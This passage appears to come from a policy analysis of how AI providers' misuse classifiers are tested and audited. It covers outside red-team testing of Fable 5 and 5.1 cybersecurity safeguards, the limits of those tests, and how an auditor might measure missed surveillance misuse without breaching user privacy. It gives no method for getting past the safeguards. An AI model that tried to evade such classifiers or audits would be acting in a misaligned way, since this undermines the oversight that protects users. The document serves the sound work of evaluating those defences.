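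Outsiders do test the classifiers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June changes, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards. These tests are useful evidence that an expert would struggle to get past the safeguards, but they can't measure how many surveillance contractors have accounts today or how many innocent users have lost theirs.

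An auditor could investigate the first of those by opening test accounts and using them as a surveillance contractor would, which wouldn't expose anyone's private conversations. To estimate how much real misuse a provider misses, the auditor would also have to read a random sample of conversations that the software had not flagged. That would intrude on innocent users, and if customers keep the records in their own cloud, the auditor might not be able to read them unless each customer agreed.

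The Commerce Department's inspector general had access to BIS's files, so it could count the end-use checks that BIS had left unfinished. OpenAI's case studies on surveillance don't include a similar count of suspicious accounts that the company investigated late or not at all.
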